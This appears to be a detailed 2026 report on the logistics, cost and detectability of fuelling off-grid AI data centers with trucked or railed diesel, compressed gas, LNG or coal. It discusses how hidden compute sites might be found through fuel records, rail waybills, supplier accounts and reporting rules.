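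Their model assumes an average speed of 45 miles an hour (72 km/h), 7 minutes at a fuel terminal's gate and 35 minutes in its loading bay. At that speed, a round trip takes 1.4 hours of driving if the source is 50 km away and 8.3 hours if it is 300 km away. For diesel, 90 minutes is a reasonable total for loading, unloading and waiting. The table below allows 2.5 hours for LNG and six hours for CNG, of which two are for filling the trailer, three for emptying it and one for waiting and connections.

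The number of drivers needed is a separate calculation. US federal rules generally let truckers drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, followed by 10 hours of rest. State rules can be stricter. California DMV's *Commercial Driver Handbook* gives a maximum of 10 driving hours for tank vehicles of more than 500 gallons that carry flammable liquid. A CNG driver doesn't wait for the trailer to fill or empty, so the table includes one hour per trip for swapping trailers at both ends.

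| Fuel for a 100 MW site | Distance to source | Round trip of the trailer (hours) | Trailers in use | Driver shifts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | 50 km | 2.9 | 3 | 6 |
| Diesel | 300 km | 9.8 | 9 | 21 |
| LNG | 50 km | 3.9 | 4 | 9 |
| LNG | 300 km | 10.8 | 11 | 25 |
| CNG | 50 km | 7.4 | 14 | 10 |
| CNG | 300 km | 14.3 | 27 | 46 |

Moving the source from 50 to 300 km away only roughly doubles the number of CNG trailers needed, because trailers spend much of their time filling and emptying at any distance. Driver shifts rise more steeply, from 10 to 46, because a driver can make five short trips in a day but only one long one. Beyond 360 to 400 km, depending on which rule applies, a round trip is too long for one driver's shift, and the operator needs overnight stops or a second driver.

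If drivers work five days a week, covering 46 shifts a day takes about 64 people, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A 500 MW site would need five times as many, or more than 300 drivers, to haul CNG from 300 km away.

The trailer numbers are based on trucks running around the clock, with drivers working in shifts, but many fuel fleets don't work that way. In Alsukairi and Morton's model, each truck runs 14 hours a day and makes about 2.4 trips under normal conditions. At that rate, a 100 MW diesel site would need nine trucks and a 500 MW site would need 43. The model assigns 759 trucks to about 5,000 gas stations across parts of seven states, so a 500 MW site would take nearly 6 percent of that fleet.

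A CNG site also needs full trailers in reserve. A six-hour reserve at 100 MW takes 11 or 12 parked trailers, and a full day's takes about 45, more than the total number of trailers on the road even when the gas is hauled 300 km. Baldwin's Hexagon presentation, *Bulk Hauling Equipment for CHG*, lists an older module that holds about 376 MMBtu at $510,000. A day's reserve for 100 MW would take about 60 of these and cost about $31 million. The same reserve of diesel would fit in one steel tank about 10 meters across and 8 meters high.

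### Bad weather and closed roads

Bad weather slows the trucks, which has the same effect as moving the fuel source farther away. If snow halves the average speed, a 100 MW CNG site 50 km from its source needs 17 trailers in use instead of 14. A site 300 km away needs 43 instead of 27, and its drivers can no longer complete a round trip in one shift. A detour that adds 100 km each way to a 300 km route raises the number of trailers in use from 27 to 33 and the driving time to just over 11 hours, slightly too long for one American driver.

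If the road closes completely, the site lives on its stored fuel. When it reopens, the trucks have to supply the normal daily burn and refill the storage as well:

**Days to recover = days of deliveries missed ÷ spare delivery capacity**

A fleet with 20 percent spare capacity can deliver 20 percent more fuel each day than the site burns, so it needs five days to refill the storage after a one-day closure. If a second storm hit within those five days, the storage would still be partly empty. An operator can shorten the recovery by hiring more trucks, but other customers are likely to want them at the same time.

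In Alsukairi and Morton's simulation, closing the fuel terminals in Memphis cut the region's delivery capacity by about 20 percent, from 14.8 to 12.0 million gallons a day. Trucks had to load elsewhere. The terminals at Jonesboro, Arkansas, took over most of the Memphis gas stations, and the average distance from Jonesboro to the stations it served rose from 57 to 96 miles. Halving the time each truck spent in a loading bay raised the region's capacity to 16.5 million gallons a day, more than making up the loss, while halving the time at the gate made almost no difference. An operator preparing for disruption might therefore gain more from faster loading than from extra trucks that would wait in the same queue.

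*UFC 3-460-03 (2003)*, a US military manual on fuel facilities, gives a design range of 300 to 600 gallons a minute for loading arms. At those rates, pumping 8,000 gallons takes about 13 to 27 minutes.

Drivers are also often scarce in emergencies. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that a shortage of fuel-truck drivers worsened the gasoline shortages after the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel line in the eastern United States, shut for six days in 2021. When Hurricane Milton hit Florida in 2024, the state lost about 40 percent of its fuel supply, and the MIT Humanitarian Supply Chain Lab's *Fuel Supply Chain Workshop Summary* (2025) lists limited driver availability among the problems that followed. Kelly points out that hospitals, utilities and emergency services would get fuel before a data center.

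Governments can relax weight limits in such cases. During the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, New Jersey let fuel trucks with a special permit weigh up to 88,000 pounds, enough for about 1,100 extra gallons of diesel per load. At that weight, a 500 MW site would need 92 tankers a day instead of 105, if the trailers had room for the extra fuel.

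## What rail changes

One train can bring a 500 MW site more than three days of diesel, while trucks would have to arrive every 14 minutes to supply the same site. To use rail, the site needs its own track or a rail terminal close enough for trucks to carry the fuel the rest of the way.

### Tank cars and trains

Rail tank cars for liquid fuels usually hold about 30,000 gallons, but the larger ones would be overweight if filled with diesel. The standard limit for a loaded car on American main lines is 286,000 pounds (130 tonnes). TrinityRail's *30,300 Gallon Non-Coiled, Insulated Tank Car* reaches that limit before it is full if the liquid weighs more than 6.58 pounds a gallon. Diesel weighs about 7.1 pounds a gallon, so the car can carry only about 27,500 gallons. Greenbrier's *28,600 Gallon DOT 117 Tank Car* (2021) has a smaller tank but carries almost as much diesel, about 27,300 gallons.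 Either car replaces nearly three and a half road tankers.

The table uses 27,500 gallons for diesel. For LNG, it uses 30,000 gallons per tank car and 10,000 per container, with gas engines generating the electricity.

| Average load | 50 MW | 100 MW | 250 MW | 500 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel: tank cars per day | 3 | 6 | 15 | 31 |
| Diesel: days between 100-car trains | 33 | 16 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
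| LNG: tank cars per day | 4 | 8 | 20 | 41 |
| LNG: containers per day | 12 | 24 | 61 | 122 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Rail Transportation of Liquefied Natural Gas* (2020) distinguishes manifest trains, which carry mixed freight for many customers, from unit trains, which carry one commodity to one destination and usually return empty. Manifest trains would suit a 100 MW site, which would need eight or nine cars of diesel per delivery if the railroad came five days a week. A 500 MW site would need 43 cars per delivery on the same schedule, enough to make unit trains attractive.

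A 100-car unit train carries 2.75 million gallons of diesel, the same as 344 road tankers. The train is 1.1 miles (1.8 km) long, not counting the locomotives, if its cars are as long as Greenbrier's *30,600 Gallon Ethanol Tank Car*.

The site also needs enough tank cars to cover the round trip. If each car takes ten days to travel, unload and return, a 500 MW site needs about 305 cars, or three full trains. American shippers mostly own or lease their tank cars. GATX, a leasing company, lists diesel among the cargoes its general-purpose cars can carry.

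### Track, unloading racks and the railroad

Trains reach a site over a spur, a branch track from the main line. Six tank cars need about 360 feet (110 meters) of track. A 100-car train needs more than a mile, which the site can provide as a loop or as several parallel tracks. With four parallel tracks, each would hold 25 cars and be about 1,500 feet (460 meters) long, not counting the switches that connect them.

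Workers empty the cars at an unloading rack, where a row of hoses beside the track connects the cars to pumps and storage tanks. Emptying 100 cars in 24 hours means pumping about 1,900 gallons a minute on average, only three or four times the rate of a fast truck bay. Moving and connecting the cars takes longer than pumping. With 25 positions at the rack, the crew would have six hours to connect, empty and replace each batch of cars.

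The storage tanks need room for a full trainload on top of the fuel left when the train arrives. The site runs on that reserve if a train is late, so a 500 MW site supplied by one train every 3.3 days needs far more storage than the same site supplied by truck.

The operator also needs a railroad to agree to connect the spur and schedule the trains. Changing trucking companies is fairly easy, but many rail customers are served by only one railroad. Trucks can also drive around a closed road, while a washed-out bridge on the spur stops every train.

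An operator could avoid building a spur by unloading at an existing rail terminal and trucking the fuel the last few miles. This shortens the truck trips but doesn't reduce their number. Railmarket's *China runs the first tanker piggyback train on Ligang railway* describes a trial in which a train carried six road fuel tankers on its wagons, along with 64 tank containers, for 74 km. The tankers can drive off at the far end without anyone transferring the fuel.

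### Why gas is harder to move by rail

Railroads rarely carry CNG. A large CNG container delivers about 450 MMBtu, while an LNG tank car holds about 2,500. Time in rail yards also ties up expensive containers. A 100 MW site needs 45 containers a day, so if a round trip by rail took a week, about 315 would be in use. They would cost about $160 million at the older model's price of $510,000 each.

LNG is physically better suited to rail, but American rules have kept it out of ordinary rail service. Before 2020, shippers needed a special permit to move LNG in tank cars from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates dangerous cargo. In April 2019, President Trump directed the Transportation Department to propose a general authorization (D.C. Circuit, 2025). PHMSA issued one in July 2020 for a new tank car with a thicker, stronger outer shell.

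Environmental groups and a coalition of states sued within weeks. PHMSA suspended the rule in 2023, and in January 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down because the agency had not prepared an environmental impact statement. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2025) restored the old rules that June. Nobody had moved LNG under the 2020 rule. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Liquid Natural Gas by Rail Rule* (2025) attributes this to the need for specialized rail cars and uncertainty over whether the rule would last.

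Shipping LNG in tank cars therefore requires a special permit again. PHMSA asked in June 2025 whether the industry wanted to ship LNG this way, but its *Pipeline Safety* (2026), a proposal published in November, covers fixed LNG facilities, not rail cars.

It would be hard to get a special permit without the plan becoming public. Energy Transport Solutions, which wanted to run LNG trains in the eastern United States, received the first one in December 2019. PHMSA's *Draft SP 20534 Environmental Assessment* (2019) describes its plan for 100-car trains, with one unloading while others travelled full or returned empty. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company left its origins and destinations out of the public copy of its application. PHMSA then named both ends of the approved route in the permit: Wyalusing, Pennsylvania, and Gibbstown, New Jersey.

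LNG trains also attract opposition, mainly because of what could happen in a derailment. The National Academies' *Preparing for LNG by Rail Tank Car* describes a simulation of a 100-car LNG train derailing at 40 miles an hour. The newer cars' stronger shells reduced the predicted number of punctures only modestly, from 5 to 4.2. PHMSA's proposal to suspend the 2020 rule drew more than 7,000 public comments, by Harvard's count. A data center that applied to run LNG trains would probably get similar attention.

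### LNG in containers

US rules allow LNG to travel by rail in portable tanks, which are insulated tanks in a frame the size of a shipping container. Each holds about 5,000 to 11,000 gallons, according to the National Academies, so a flatcar with one tank carries no more than a truck does. The carrier also needs approval from the Federal Railroad Administration, and that approval can be limited to specific routes. Florida East Coast Railway's approval covered trips of about 15 and 23 miles from a yard near Miami to two ports, and the Federal Railroad Administration (2018) noted that other routes would need a separate request.

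A 2016 trial in Alaska shows how small these operations have been. Trucks took containers 70 miles to a gas plant to be filled and brought them back to the rail yard in Anchorage. A freight train then hauled them 350 miles to Fairbanks, where trucks covered the last 4.5 miles, according to Offshore Energy's *Alaska Railroad to begin LNG transport tests*. The Associated Press (2016) reported that the first trip would carry two 40-foot containers and that seven more round trips would follow over the next four weeks. If every trip carried two containers, the trial moved less LNG than a 100 MW site burns in a day.

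*LNG by Rail* (2015), Alaska Railroad's briefing for state legislators, lists freight service five nights a week. Supplying 100 MW on that schedule would take about 34 containers a night. The Federal Railroad Administration (2019) still described Alaska's LNG traffic as a few test shipments.

Japan has the longest record of moving LNG by rail. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Japex uses new method for LNG transport*, the energy company Japex turned to rail because Japanese rules required at least two drivers on long LNG truck trips. Natural Gas World reports that Japex calculates rail is cheaper than road beyond 250 km, and that its freight trains carry up to 40 containers. The National Academies put Japan's total at 8 to 10 railcars a day. Even if each of ten cars carried two of the largest standard containers, they would deliver 220,000 gallons a day, slightly less than the 244,000 that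 a 100 MW site needs.

In 2021 the National Academies counted only three other countries actively moving LNG by rail: Germany, Portugal and Spain. All three used portable tanks. A carrier has since tested a route from the Benelux countries to Poland, according to Railmarket's *First intermodal LNG rail delivery by Paneuropa to Poland completed*.

Vietnam's first LNG train left in September 2024 with 16 containers (PV GAS, 2024), enough fuel to generate 100 MW for about 16 hours. The train was to travel nearly 2,000 km, and road tankers were then to take the gas to customers (Nguyen and Minh, 2024, *PV Gas launches first LNG train on south-north railway route*). As of 2025, China had no standard specification for railway LNG containers, according to a study by engineers at a Chinese train manufacturer (Geng, Zhai and colleagues, 2025, *铁路运输LNG罐式集装箱强度评估研究*).

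Rail could technically supply a large site with LNG. But a 500 MW site would need 122 containers a day, several times Japan's entire LNG rail traffic, so its operator would have to create a rail operation larger than any of these. Diesel is much easier for an operator who wants to use rail soon.

### Coal

Railways already deliver coal to power stations on a far larger scale. A typical American coal plant needs about 10.5 MMBtu per MWh, and the coal it burns contains about 19 MMBtu per short ton. A 500 MW plant therefore burns about 6,600 short tons, or 6,000 tonnes, a day. With coal that contains more energy per ton, the figure can fall below 5,000 tonnes. Each rail car carries about 109 tonnes, so a plant burning 6,000 tonnes a day needs 55 cars a day, or a 100-car train about every 44 hours.

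These amounts are small compared with the coal that China's railways already carry. CGTN (2025) reports that the national railways moved 464 million tonnes of coal for power generation in the first four months of 2025. That is about 3.9 million tonnes a day, and a 500 MW plant would add less than 0.2 percent. *Freight train line celebrates 25 years of coal transport* (Han, 2025) describes a line where a single heavy train carries 20,000 tonnes, enough to supply such a plant for more than three days.

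A new coal plant would stand out, though the trains supplying it hardly would. The plant needs a tall boiler building, a chimney, large cooling equipment and conveyors, and it takes years to build. A 30-day supply of coal weighs 180,000 tonnes and is usually stored in the open. If a tenth of the coal is ash, the plant also has to dispose of 600 tonnes of ash a day. Diesel and gas engines fit in low halls or containers and leave no ash.

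A data center is easier to hide beside an existing coal plant, because analysts already expect to see trains, a chimney and a coal pile there. They would have to discover that some of the plant's electricity now goes to chips next door.

### Fewer arrivals, a fixed location and more records

Rail greatly reduces the traffic that neighbors can see. Supplying a 500 MW diesel site by road takes 210 truck passages a day. With 100-car trains, one full train arrives and one empty train leaves every 3.3 days, and on the main line they look like other tank trains.

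However, a rail-fed site has to connect to the rail network, which is already mapped. A new spur is visible in satellite images during and after construction. Analysts who suspected a rail-fed site could check the spurs one by one, while a truck-fed site could be almost anywhere with a decent road.

From above, a data center that receives diesel by rail would look much like a fuel terminal, with tanks and a long unloading rack. But a terminal that receives 31 rail cars of diesel a day and distributes it by road sends out about 105 loaded tanker trucks a day, while a data center sends out none. An analyst who watched both the track and the gate would therefore have reason to ask where the fuel goes.

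Rail shipments also leave detailed records. A 500 MW site would receive about 11,000 carloads of diesel a year, and each shipment would have a waybill listing the sender, recipient, cargo, route and cars. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates American railroads, collects a sample of waybills every year. Because fuel is hazardous cargo, the train crew carries papers that show each car's contents and position in the train, and the cars display warning placards. Railroads also record the cars' movements using trackside readers that scan their radio tags.

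Trucking companies also keep delivery records, but an operator can divide the work among several of them so that none sees the total. If the site has a single rail spur, one railroad handles every rail delivery and can see the total. The railroad may not notice anything unusual, since diesel is an ordinary cargo, and outsiders normally can't read individual waybills. An operator could also buy the fuel through a company with a harmless-sounding name, but the railroad would still know which spur it delivered to and how many cars it left there.

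## Where the fuel comes from: capacity, contracts and price

Someone has to refine, compress or liquefy the fuel before a truck can deliver it. The United States has ample diesel, but a 500 MW site would burn about as much CNG as the largest CNG trucking company delivers to all its customers, or far more LNG than the leading small-scale producer makes.

### Diesel from a terminal

Diesel usually travels from the refinery to a fuel terminal by pipeline or barge. The terminal stores it in large tanks and pumps it into tanker trucks at a loading rack, a row of bays with hoses or loading arms.

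A 500 MW site burns 20,000 barrels a day, about 0.5 percent of the roughly 4 million barrels of diesel and similar fuels that Americans use a day. A single large seller could supply it. The Canadian oil company Suncor sold 654,800 barrels of refined products a day in the second quarter of 2026, according to CCentral's *Suncor Energy reports record downstream fuel sales and profit growth* (2026). The site would take about 3 percent of that.

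The same purchase would be large for one terminal. The United States has roughly 1,300 fuel terminals. If they load all of the 200 billion gallons a year that AFPM says trucks carry, the average terminal loads about 420,000 gallons a day, most of it gasoline. A 500 MW site needs twice that in diesel alone. Filling the site's 105 tankers a day would keep two and a half loading bays busy around the clock, if each truck takes the 35 minutes that Alsukairi and Morton assume.

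An operator could avoid crowding one terminal by spreading its purchases over ten, with ten or eleven loads a day from each. Longer drives add little to the cost. If a truck costs $2.50 a mile to run, getting fuel from 300 km away instead of 50 km adds about $780 to each round trip, or $7 per MWh of electricity. For CNG, the increase is about $15 per MWh, because each load generates less than half as much electricity.

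The diesel market can still tighten. Suncor's exports of refined products rose 80 percent in 2026 as it looked for new ways to reach markets short of fuel, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Suncor seeking new ways to deliver fuel around the globe* (2026). A diesel-powered site would have to compete with those markets on price.

### Compressed gas from a hub

CNG comes from a hub, where compressors take gas from a pipeline and fill trailers. Compressors and trailers limit how much can be delivered. Gas is not scarce, since generating 500 MW takes only about 0.1 percent of US production.

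Certarus, a subsidiary of the Canadian fuel distributor Superior Plus, says it has the largest fleet of CNG trailers in North America. It delivered 7.04 million MMBtu in the third quarter of 2024, according to Superior Plus, enough to run about 375 MW of gas engines. Superior Plus' *Superior Raises Medium-Term Growth Outlook; Announces Q1 2026 Results* (2026) reports a record 9.38 million MMBtu for the first quarter of 2026, enough for about 510 MW. Part of that increase is seasonal, and deliveries were only 6 percent higher than in the first quarter of 2025.

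The number of trailers sets a similar limit. Certarus averaged 869 trailers in the second quarter of 2025 (Superior Plus, *Superior Announces Q2 2025 Results with Strong First Half*, 2025). Its contract to fuel 135 MW of generators at one data center will need about 200 of them (Superior Plus, *Superior Announces Significant Data Center Growth at Certarus*). At that ratio, a 500 MW site would need about 740 trailers, or 85 percent of that fleet.

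A supplier can add a modest amount of capacity quickly. In May 2026 Certarus announced a new hub near Salt Lake City and a contract for a 60 MW data center, and expected to start deliveries that month. Larger projects take longer. Certarus announced the 135 MW contract in April 2026 and expects to start deliveries in mid-2027.

The hub has a pipeline connection even though the data center does not. A hidden operator could build a private hub to avoid dealing with a company like Certarus, but would still have to buy gas through a pipeline company's meter. For a 100 MW site with gas engines, that meter would record about 20,400 MMBtu a day.

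### LNG from a liquefaction plant

American liquefaction plants that load LNG onto trucks are mostly small. One at George West, Texas, makes 100,000 gallons a day and can load two trailers in less than an hour, according to Chart Industries' *Small-Scale LNG Liquefaction* (2016). At that rate it could load more than 40 trailers a day, but it makes only enough LNG to fill ten, which would support about 41 MW.

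The plant's owner, Stabilis Solutions, calls itself North America's largest small-scale LNG producer and distributor. Its *Bringing Energy Where You Need It* puts the company's total capacity, including a second plant in Louisiana, at just over 130,000 gallons a day. A 50 MW site would use nearly all of that capacity.

Stabilis can sell more than it makes because it has contracts with over 25 other LNG and hydrogen plants, according to its *Proven experience delivering distributed energy to customers for 15+ years*. It will probably need those plants for its two-year, $200 million data center contract. If most of that money pays for fuel, then at any price below $2.10 a gallon, or about $25 per MMBtu, it would buy more LNG than Stabilis's own two plants can make in two years.

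A new plant takes years to build and needs customers in advance. Stabilis plans to open a plant in Galveston, Texas, by the third quarter of 2028 that would make 350,000 gallons a day, mainly as ship fuel (ENGINE's *Stabilis plans 2028 launch for Galveston LNG bunkering facility* (2026)). At an earlier stage, buyers had committed to about 25 percent of the output, and the company needed many more commitments before deciding to build (LNG Prime's *Stabilis still targets Q1 FID for Galveston LNG project*).

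The table converts these capacities into the average load each could support if all the fuel went to one site.

| Source of fuel | Daily output | Load it could support |
|---|---|---|
| George West LNG plant | 100,000 gallons | 41 MW |
| Both Stabilis plants | 130,000 gallons | 53 MW |
| Planned Galveston LNG plant | 350,000 gallons | 143 MW |
| Certarus, third quarter of 2024 | 76,500 MMBtu | 375 MW |
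| Certarus, first quarter of 2026 | 104,200 MMBtu | 511 MW |
| Average US fuel terminal, if it loaded only diesel | 420,000 gallons | 250 MW |

Large LNG terminals handle far more gas. US export plants can liquefy more than 18 billion cubic feet a day, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2025). A 500 MW site would need about 0.5 percent of that, and one large LNG ship carries enough to run it for about five weeks. But export plants mainly load ships, so their owners would have to add truck bays to serve a site by road.

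Many import terminals outside the United States already load LNG onto trucks. In China, trucks distribute tens of millions of tonnes a year, and a 500 MW site would need about 0.7 million. The American shortage of trucked LNG therefore may not apply in other countries.

### What a supply contract contains

A site could buy fuel on the spot market, paying the day's price for each load without a long-term commitment. This works for diesel while supply is plentiful, but in a shortage terminals usually serve contract customers first and ration the rest. Spot buying is much harder for CNG because the seller also needs enough trailers to deliver the 45 loads a day that a 100 MW site needs. Small LNG plants commit much of their output to other customers in advance, so they may have little left to sell.

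A large site therefore needs a firm contract, in which the supplier promises a set volume every day. Allan MacDonald, chief executive of Certarus's parent company, said in MarketBeat's *Superior Plus Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that Certarus makes firm commitments on reliability and safety but does not take the risk of changing gas prices, which falls on the customer.

In return, the supplier usually wants a minimum payment, often called take-or-pay. Suppose a contract covers 20,000 MMBtu a day at $12 per MMBtu, and the customer must pay for at least 80 percent. If a training run ends and the site burns only 10,000 MMBtu a day, the customer still pays for 16,000, including $72,000 a day for fuel it doesn't use. Stabilis's data center contract also has a minimum value, according to MarketBeat (2026).

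The minimum protects the supplier, which has to buy equipment for the customer. Superior Plus raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $160 million to $230 million, mainly to serve data centers, and expects a similar level in 2027. On the earnings call, its chief financial officer, Grier Colter, said that CNG trailers last much longer than a typical contract. If a customer signs for two to four years, the supplier's return depends less on finding work for the trailers afterwards.

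Suppliers also want to know that the customer can pay, so a new company might have to provide a large deposit, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from its parent. A parent's guarantee would identify an operator who wants to hide behind a shell company. Paying in advance avoids the guarantee, but a payment of tens of millions of dollars from an unknown company would attract a bank's attention.

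Diesel contracts need less of this because the tankers and terminals already exist and have many other customers. A supplier who loses one buyer can send the trucks elsewhere. An operator could sign several ordinary contracts instead of a single large one.

### The cost per megawatt-hour

The fuel cost of a megawatt-hour is the delivered price of the fuel multiplied by the amount the generator burns to produce it. Gas engines burn 8.5 MMBtu per MWh, so each $1 per MMBtu in the fuel price adds $8.50 per MWh. Diesel engines burn 70 gallons per MWh, so each $1 per gallon adds $70 per MWh.

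According to Stan, the research firm East Daley Analytics estimates that trucked CNG costs about four times as much as gas at a major trading hub, once labor, equipment and the trucks' own fuel are included. If hub gas costs $3 per MMBtu, the delivered gas costs $12 per MMBtu, and the fuel for each MWh of electricity costs $102.

The table uses that hub price and delivered prices of $1.25 a gallon for LNG and $3.50 a gallon for diesel. These are round numbers for comparison, not current quotes.

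| Fuel | Delivered price | Fuel cost per MWh | Yearly fuel cost at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas at the hub price | $3 per MMBtu | $26 | $22 million |
| Trucked CNG | $12 per MMBtu | $102 | $89 million |
| Trucked LNG | $15 per MMBtu | $127 | $111 million |
| Diesel | $3.50 per gallon | $245 | $215 million |

East Daley's estimate that delivered gas costs four times the hub price holds only near the hub price the firm used. Most of the extra cost pays for compressors, trailers and drivers, which cost about the same whatever the gas costs. At a hub price of $3, the multiple implies a delivered price of $12, of which $9 is the cost of delivery. If gas rose to $5, the delivered price would be about $14, or 2.8 times the hub price, rather than the $20 the multiple would give.

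Certarus's accounts support a delivery cost in this range. Its operating costs were $7.58 per MMBtu in the first quarter of 2026, apparently excluding the gas. Its earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, which have to cover the trailers as well as profit, were another $4.09. Adding gas at $3 suggests an average price of about $14.70. A large site with steady demand should pay less than the average customer, so East Daley's estimate is plausible. The 135 MW contract also works out to about $100 per MWh at full load, although Superior Plus does not specify whether that includes the gas.

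Expensive fuel makes efficient generators more valuable. Compared with engines, the best new fuel cells save about $8 per MWh when gas is $3 per MMBtu and $32 per MWh when trucked CNG is $12. At 100 MW, the larger saving is about $28 million a year. An operator who had to rely on trucks permanently would have a strong reason to buy fuel cells even if it were not trying to hide.

### Fuel compared with chips

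Trucked fuel costs more than pipeline gas but less than the chips it powers. An H100, together with its share of the server, uses about 1.3 kW, or 11.4 MWh a year. If the chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, it costs $6,000 a year. Fuel to run it costs about $290 a year at the hub price of gas, $1,160 with trucked CNG and $2,790 with diesel. Trucking the gas adds about $870 a year to each chip's fuel bill, or 14 to 15 percent of the chip's yearly cost.

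A 100 MW data center that opens six months late loses $500 to $600 million in revenue, at Thomas's figure of $10 to $12 billion per gigawatt per year. Running it on trucked CNG for those six months costs only $33 million more than running it on gas at the hub price.

MacDonald made the same argument on the earnings call, that the cost of CNG is very small compared with a data center's total costs or revenue. He was promoting his company's product, but his claim is consistent with the arithmetic.

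The cost would probably not deter someone who wanted to hide a data center either. Diesel is easier to buy discreetly than CNG, but at 100 MW it would cost about $125 million more a year. That is a lot for a commercial operator, but a government or a large company that had already spent $2 or $3 billion on chips could afford it. A shortage of trailers or LNG plants is a more serious obstacle than the price.

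### Traces in company accounts and equipment orders

Publicly traded gas suppliers have to publish their results, and one data center can noticeably change them. A 100 MW site with gas engines would use 1.84 million MMBtu in a quarter, about 20 percent of Certarus's record volume. Certarus's volume grew by only 0.55 million MMBtu from the previous year, enough to supply about 30 MW. Investors would ask where so much new demand came from.

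The effect would be even larger for Stabilis. Its data center contract averages $25 million a quarter, while its revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was $10.4 million, according to MarketBeat.

An analyst could not tell from a large diesel seller's accounts whether it supplied a 500 MW data center. Suncor's sales in the second quarter of 2026, for example, were 54,300 barrels a day higher than a year earlier, an increase nearly three times such a site's demand.

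Even when the extra volume is obvious, a supplier's accounts may not identify the buyer. Superior Plus' *Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2026), for example, gives one figure for all the CNG the company sold in a quarter. A supplier could also truthfully describe a hidden data center as an industrial power customer. Privately owned suppliers often publish no volumes.

Equipment orders can show new demand before any fuel arrives. In July 2026, Hexagon Agility (2026) announced its largest order for CNG transport modules, worth about $100 million, from Certarus, which can buy another $25 million worth by 2028. At the $510,000 that Baldwin's presentation gives for an older module, $100 million would buy about 196. The new modules are larger and probably cost more, so the order is likely for fewer. Still, the order is roughly the number of trailers that Certarus needs for the 135 MW contract.

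Three days later, Marcellus Drilling News' *No Pipeline?* (2026) described the order as a sign of strong demand from AI data centers for trucked gas. The trade newsletter called this connecting the dots, but Hexagon had mentioned data center demand in the title of its announcement. The case shows that people in the industry read such announcements, but it doesn't show that they could have identified a buyer who wanted to stay hidden.

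To avoid notice, an operator could order trailers through several companies or buy used ones. That would be difficult on a large scale, because only a few manufacturers make the biggest modules and they would notice a new customer ordering hundreds. An operator using diesel wouldn't have this problem, since ordinary tankers are easy to hire.

### Tax reports and cargo papers

Because diesel is taxed, American terminal operators report every month to the Internal Revenue Service, listing the fuel that arrived and left, who owned it and which state it was going to. These reports are confidential and don't identify the final customer's site. A tax official could see that a company had bought large amounts of diesel for delivery in Nevada, but would need the company's own records to find the address.

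Diesel for generators is exempt from the federal highway tax of 24.4 cents a gallon. Sellers add red dye to most tax-free diesel so that inspectors can recognize it in a truck's fuel tank. A 100 MW site burns about 61 million gallons a year, so the exemption is worth $15 million a year. An operator could avoid standing out as a huge buyer of dyed diesel by buying the taxed kind and never claiming the money back, which is fairly cheap at $17 per MWh.

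Truck drivers, like train crews, carry a shipping paper that identifies the hazardous cargo and its quantity. Shippers must keep their copies for two years and carriers for one. A 100 MW site with gas engines would receive about 16,500 loads of CNG a year, each with its own paper. The four-digit number on the truck's placards is 1971 for CNG and 1972 for LNG.

Nobody collects all these papers in one place. The shipper and carrier keep them, and an inspector normally sees one only after stopping the truck or visiting the company. This makes them much less useful for finding a site, but they would be excellent evidence about a site already under suspicion, because an investigator could add up the quantities to get its daily fuel burn and, from that, its average load.

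Gas that crosses the U.S. border is easier to track because the U.S. Department of Energy (2022) publishes data on all imports and exports of natural gas, including small shipments of LNG. The volume of LNG trucked from Texas to a data center in Mexico would appear in public statistics, while the volume of a delivery within the United States would not.

### Borrowing from money-laundering controls

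One idea for finding hidden data centers is to copy the controls on money laundering. Banks have to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions to a government agency. The agency can combine reports from many banks, so it may recognize a pattern that no single bank could see. A similar system for AI would collect company registrations, shipments of servers, building permits, job advertisements, electricity use and satellite images, and look for connections among them.

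Fuel records would be a useful addition to purchasing and hiring records. Suppose a new company buys 70 large diesel generators, imports cooling equipment and hires network technicians. Each of these steps has an innocent explanation, and the company might never have switched anything on. If tankers then deliver 168,000 gallons of diesel a day to the company's site, an analyst knows that the site is running at about 100 MW. The cooling equipment and technicians suggest that it is a data center.

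A data center operator could hide how much fuel it buys by splitting its orders among suppliers, much as money launderers split a large deposit to stay below the amount that a bank must report. If ten suppliers shared the deliveries to a 100 MW diesel site, each would send about two tankers a day, an ordinary order for a fuel distributor. Adding up deliveries by address instead of by customer or supplier would counter this, since all the fuel has to reach the same generators.

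A government could, for example, require sellers to report every delivery to any site that takes more than 50,000 gallons of diesel a day from all its suppliers combined. That would cover diesel sites above about 30 MW. No single supplier would know the combined total, so in practice sellers would have to report smaller deliveries too, and the agency would add them up. An operator might respond by sending the fuel to a depot a few miles away and moving it to the site in private trucks. The depot would then show up as a large buyer that sold no fuel to anyone else.

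Such a system would produce false alarms because large open-pit mines can burn as much diesel as a 100 MW data center, and remote power plants and military bases also buy a lot. Financial firms in the United States file several million suspicious-activity reports a year, and few lead to a prosecution. A fuel system should be easier to manage because far fewer places burn 50,000 gallons a day, and an inspector can visit a site to check whether it is a mine.

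The greater difficulty is legal authority. American fuel sellers have no general duty to report a customer who buys an unusual amount. A government could require sellers in its own territory to report such purchases, which might expose a company hiding a data center from that government. The requirement would not help a government find a data center hidden by a rival government, because the rival would control both the fuel records and the agency that collected them.

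## AI data centers that already run on trucked gas

鲍 notes that, until recently, trucked gas mostly went to mines, drilling sites and other places far from the grid. Certarus has signed at least six data center contracts since September 2025, and Oracle has used trucked gas in Utah and Texas. Outsiders learned the size of some of these supplies long before they learned the customers' names.

### Contracts without a customer's name

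On September 3, 2025, Certarus announced that it would supply gas for about 50 MW of generation at an American data center. It described the customer only as a major "hyperscale" operator, the industry's term for a company that runs very large data centers. Equipment was already on its way. Certarus would deliver around the clock, from the first generator tests through full-power operation, until the site got its pipeline. It would bring portable compressors as well as trailers, so it did not need a permanent hub nearby.

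The 135 MW contract followed in April 2026. Superior Plus said it would last two and a half years and expected it to bring in more than $300 million in revenue, but did not mention a site. It described its partner only as a global leader in power generation. Oladimeji (2026), in *Certarus lands 135MW onsite gas supply deal for US data center*, reported that the customer and location were undisclosed.

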